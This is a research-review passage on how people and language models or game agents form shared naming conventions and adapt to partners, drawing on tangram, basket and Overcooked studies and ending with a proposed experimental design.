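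In a 1992 experiment that Hawkins and colleagues discuss, a new matcher took over after six rounds. Directors went back to longer descriptions and then developed new short names with that partner. They evidently didn't assume that a stranger would know the old ones. But a community could never develop a shared convention if people learned nothing general from their partners.

The model resolves this with two levels of belief. It uses φₖ for what words mean to partner *k*, Θ for how meanings are distributed across the community, and Dₖ for what has happened so far with partner *k*. Bayes' rule then gives

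P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) P(φₖ | Θ) P(Θ).

Interactions with one partner mainly change beliefs about that partner. They also slightly change beliefs about the community, and these become the prior for the next partner.

For example, suppose a speaker calls one of the figures "skater" and at first thinks the share of the community that would understand the name is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. The table compares this speaker's estimate of the chance that the next stranger will understand the name, under the two-level model, with the estimates of a speaker who assumes that everyone uses words alike and one who assumes that partners have nothing in common.

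| Past partners, all of whom understood "skater" | Everyone alike | Nothing in common | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | about 100% | 50% | 67% |
| 2 | about 100% | 50% | 75% |
| 3 | about 100% | 50% | 80% |

A speaker with two levels of belief should go back to longer descriptions with each new partner, but less so each time. Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 92 people in groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members, using the same four tangrams throughout.

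Messages to the same partner became about 17% shorter from one block to the next. When the partner changed, they became about 54% longer. The first messages to each new partner were about 18% shorter than those to the previous partner. These percentages assume that the published regressions use natural logarithms. Neither of the simpler theories predicts all three changes. Members who weren't currently playing together also came to use more of the same words.

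On this account, a person's first description to a stranger depends on their earlier partners, much as an agent's prior depends on its training population. Nearly all of those partners have been human, which may matter when the person is paired with a non-human partner.

### People and GPT-5 in the tangram game

In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether people and language models can develop names together. They kept data from 109 students in their first experiment. Each pair saw a grid of ten tangrams for 50 rounds, and each figure was the target five times. The players took turns as director and matcher, and after every round both saw the intended figure and the chosen one.

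Some students played with another student, and others played with GPT-5 set to low reasoning effort. The researchers didn't tell the students which kind of partner they had. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the students, plus a required format for its answers. Copies of GPT-5 also played with each other.

Jones and colleagues measured whether pairs reused their words by comparing each description of a figure with the previous one. They divided the number of words the two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words across both.

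| Pair | Accuracy, first block | Accuracy by the end | Words per description | Word overlap by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81% | 93% | 20, falling to 6 | 0.43 |
| Person and GPT-5 | 54% | about 70% | falling to about 30 | 0.30 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% | 99% | 58, falling to 56 | about twice that of human pairs |

All three kinds of pair improved significantly on all three measures, but the mixed pairs ended with much lower accuracy than the others. The two copies of GPT-5 barely reduced the number of words they used. They found long descriptions that worked and kept repeating them.

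The overlap measure favours pairs that repeat a long description over pairs that shorten it. If "leaping dancer with one raised arm" becomes "leaping dancer", the pair has kept its name for the figure, but the overlap is only 2/6, or 0.33. A pair that repeats the long version scores 1. The overlap for human pairs therefore probably understates how consistent they were.

The difference between model pairs and mixed pairs resembles the one between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. But the Hanabi agents had fixed their conventions in training, whereas GPT-5 started at about the same level with its copy as with people, and the gap opened during the game. By the second block, the model pairs had reached 86%.

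One possible reason is that people and GPT-5 describe the figures differently. Human pairs used analogies, such as "the ice skater", in 68% of their messages. Only 5% of messages between copies of GPT-5 relied on analogies alone, and the rest described the figure's geometry or combined the two. When people were paired with GPT-5, they often proposed a short name that GPT-5 didn't adopt.

GPT-5 also made poor use of feedback from people. In most pairings, directors stayed closer to their previous description of a figure if the matcher had chosen correctly. When GPT-5 described figures to a person, a correct choice made no significant difference to how closely it kept to its previous description. People contributed to the problem too, by writing longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people.

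### A prompt for humanlike style

To test whether GPT-5's style caused the trouble, Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they told it to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They kept 39 sessions with this prompt, 39 with the original prompt and 32 between two people.

The new prompt made messages in mixed pairs about as short as those in human pairs. It also raised accuracy, though the evidence for this is weak (*p* = 0.04). It didn't significantly increase word overlap, and human pairs still scored much higher on both measures.

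Participants rated the restyled GPT-5 as more helpful and adaptable than the original, but less so than a human partner. They took the restyled model for a person 59% of the time, compared with 12% for the original and 84% for actual people. Much of the gap remained even though participants suspected a machine far less often, so that suspicion doesn't seem to explain all of it.

Copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt did well with each other, using messages as short as those of human pairs. Jones and colleagues had refined the prompt on games of this kind, so the good results are unsurprising. They conclude that partners need to see the figures in compatible ways, as well as be able to repeat each other's words. Another possibility is that GPT-5 shortened its messages because it was prompted to, and sometimes dropped a detail that its partner still needed.

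### Why other trials disagree

In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models got worse with practice. (LVLMs are large language models that can also process images.) One player, the director, described 12 baskets in a given order, and the other, the matcher, had to find each one among 16 and put it in the right place. Each game had four rounds with the same baskets, and the players kept their roles. The model was GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off, and 103 people took part.

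| Director | Matcher | Pairs | Accuracy, first round | Average change per round, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 32 | 80% | +4.0 |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | 22 | lowest of the four | −1.1 (not significant) |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 17 | 85% | −15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 18 | 92% | −5.3 |

Part of the decline was unrelated to names and arose because GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order in later rounds. This error made the matcher's sequence wrong even if every description was clear. It couldn't happen in the tangram game, where the program showed the director one figure at a time.

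Reasoning also seems to improve accuracy. When Zeng and colleagues reran the games between two copies of GPT-5.2 with low, medium and high reasoning effort, accuracy in the last round was between 92% and 100%, compared with 77% without reasoning. They see no sign of growing common ground in these runs because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that already places 11 of 12 baskets correctly has little room to improve. They ran each setting at most twice, so this is only weak evidence that GPT-5.2 without reasoning lost track of the task.

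The results of the two trials are more consistent for mismatched partners. When Zeng and colleagues paired GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy in the last round ranged from 8% to 63%, again with at most two runs per pairing. Models from different developers may therefore have some of the same trouble with each other that they have with people.

In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a model did form conventions with people, after training for this purpose. The method rewards the two things that the speaker in Hawkins and colleagues' model cares about:

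1. A speaker model and a listener model play a game with four pictures, each of which comes up five times.
2. In every round, the speaker produces four descriptions of the target, and the listener guesses from each one separately.
3. The program takes the shortest description that led to a correct guess. It trains the speaker to prefer this one to any that were longer or led to a wrong guess.

Suppose the target is a photo of kites over a beach, and another picture also shows kites. "Two kites over a beach" and "beach" both work, but "kites" fails. The speaker learns to prefer "beach" to both of the others. Descriptions get shorter over a game, but training doesn't directly require this, because it never compares a description with earlier ones.

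Vaduguru and colleagues then had people play as listeners. Over a game with photographs, the trained speaker's messages became 41% shorter while listeners' success rose by about 15%. With tangrams, messages became 29% shorter and success rose by 27%. People also responded faster to this speaker than to one trained only for success, whose messages became 7% longer over a game. When the listener was a model, a speaker trained only for brevity did little better than chance.

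This is good evidence that models can learn to use fewer words without confusing people. The task was easier than the one Jones and colleagues used, since the listener chose among four pictures instead of ten and the model never had to interpret a person's descriptions. Some human directors didn't shorten their messages either, and listeners took longer to respond to them.

Two other papers also distinguish success at a task from adaptation to a partner. *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication* (2026) concludes from earlier experiments that models can be accurate without consistently adapting as people do. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that model agents succeed in tangram games without forming agreements specific to a partner. Models released since GPT-5.2 may do better.

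### Overcooked with people

In Overcooked, both cooks act at the same time, and a person reveals a strategy through movements instead of words. The most informative trial of adaptation is in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies*, where 119 people played with TALENTS, the agent that revises its estimate of a partner's type after every action.

Each person played three four-minute games in one of three kitchens (Hallway, Open or Forced Coordination), with a different agent each time. Two of the three agents were the baselines from the simulated tests, GAMMA and the single best response. The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed, because an agent can act ten times a second and a person only three or four.

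After each game, participants rated their workload, how fluently the team had worked, their trust in the agent, its coordination and their satisfaction. TALENTS achieved significantly higher team scores than both baselines. The paper says that TALENTS also beat both baselines on subjective ratings, but the tests it describes don't establish this for GAMMA. The differences it reports in fluency and trust are between TALENTS and the other baseline, the single best response.

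The researchers excluded games with inactive players and questionnaires from people who got check questions wrong, so these results don't cover all 119 people. If the researchers used the standard analysis for this design, the published statistics imply that about 86 people remained for the scores and 64 for the ratings.

The score comparison also combines the three kitchens. With simulated partners, TALENTS did worse than the single best response in Forced Coordination. The combined result doesn't show whether TALENTS did better than the single best response in that kitchen with human partners, or whether its results in the other two kitchens made up for a lower score there.

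People's ratings can also differ from the scores, because people judge more than the result. In the basket game, GPT-5.2 as director began with slightly higher accuracy than human pairs, but people who worked with it gave it only 2.1 out of 5 for how much the collaboration improved. That rating fits the results of the later rounds much better than those of the first. In the tangram game, the restyled GPT-5 got higher ratings than the original on every measure, though its accuracy improved only modestly.

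### Who adapted to whom

If a person and an agent score more in their fifth game than in their first, the agent may have learned about the person. The person may also have learned how the agent behaves and worked around it, or simply become better at the game. Similarly, an agent that scores more with people than another agent does may be better at adapting to them, or it may just be a more robust static generalist.

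The TALENTS trial can't distinguish between these explanations. TALENTS differs from GAMMA in how it sorts training partners, learns a response to each type and tracks the partner during a game, and any of these differences could have produced the higher score. The researchers tested a version that couldn't keep up with changes in its partner, but only with simulated partners.

People adapt to agents, but not always in helpful ways. Some matchers in the basket game asked GPT-5.2 to clarify its descriptions, got no useful answer and stopped asking. Successful human pairs also ask fewer questions, so an observer could mistake this for a sign that the pair needed less clarification.

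Clone bot in Hanabi and the imitated human cook in the tests of FCP are fixed imitations of people. They never learn, so an agent's score with them can't be explained by the partner adapting. But tests with them also leave out human learning, which matters in practice. A real person might learn what an off-belief agent's hints mean and do better with it than clone bot does.

When each person plays with several agents, the order can also distort the results. Hawkins and colleagues argue that people carry expectations from one partner to the next. Someone who has just played with a passive agent may take charge in the next game, which would help an agent that follows and hurt one that leads. Varying the order across people keeps this from always favouring the same agent, but the carry-over still adds noise.

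### A design that would separate them

Researchers can erase an agent's memory but not a person's, and they can show an agent records of someone it has never met. This makes it possible to vary separately what each side knows about the other:

1. Every participant plays five practice games. Half play with the agent under test and half with some other agent.
2. Before the next game, the researchers either erase the agent's memory or load it with records of this participant's practice games.
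3. The participant then plays one scored game with the agent, without knowing what it remembers.

Everyone has had the same amount of practice, so general skill at the game should be about equal. The results might look like this (the scores are invented):

| | Person new to the agent | Person has practised with the agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's memory erased** | 100 | 130 |
| **Agent has records of the person** | 110 | 150 |

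Here the agent's knowledge of the person alone adds 10 points, and the person's knowledge of the agent alone adds 30. Another 10 points appear only when each knows the other. If the same pair played six games in a row, researchers would measure the full gain of 50 points, plus any gain from practice, and might credit it all to the agent.

A stricter test would add a third kind of memory, the records of a different participant. If the agent does just as well with these, it has learned about people in general or about the game, but nothing specific to its partner. The same test would work for language models. If a model shortens its descriptions just as much after reading someone else's conversation, it is shortening them on a fixed schedule and not in response to its partner.

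TALENTS needs one more comparison, because it adapts within a game and would start learning again even with an empty memory. The researchers could switch off its updating and have it play its response to one type of partner for the whole game. They should choose the type whose response works best with people on average, since a random choice would make the fixed version needlessly weak. The fixed version's score with people new to it would measure robustness, and the difference between the two versions' scores would measure what adapting during the game adds.

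Tangram games can also show, within a single session, whether pairs shorten their descriptions only for figures they have already named. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents* (2025), five figures appeared in every block and five others only once. If descriptions of the one-time figures also get shorter in later blocks, repeated naming of those figures can't be the reason. Each participant also described a separate set of 20 figures alone, before meeting the partner and again afterwards, which shows what they learned from the game.

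Such trials need many participants. If people's scores have a standard deviation of 50 points, a trial needs about 44 people in each of its two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the example's 30-point effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting the 10-point effect takes about 390 in each. Researchers could use fewer people by having each person play with both versions of the agent's memory, but what the person learned in the first game would affect the second.
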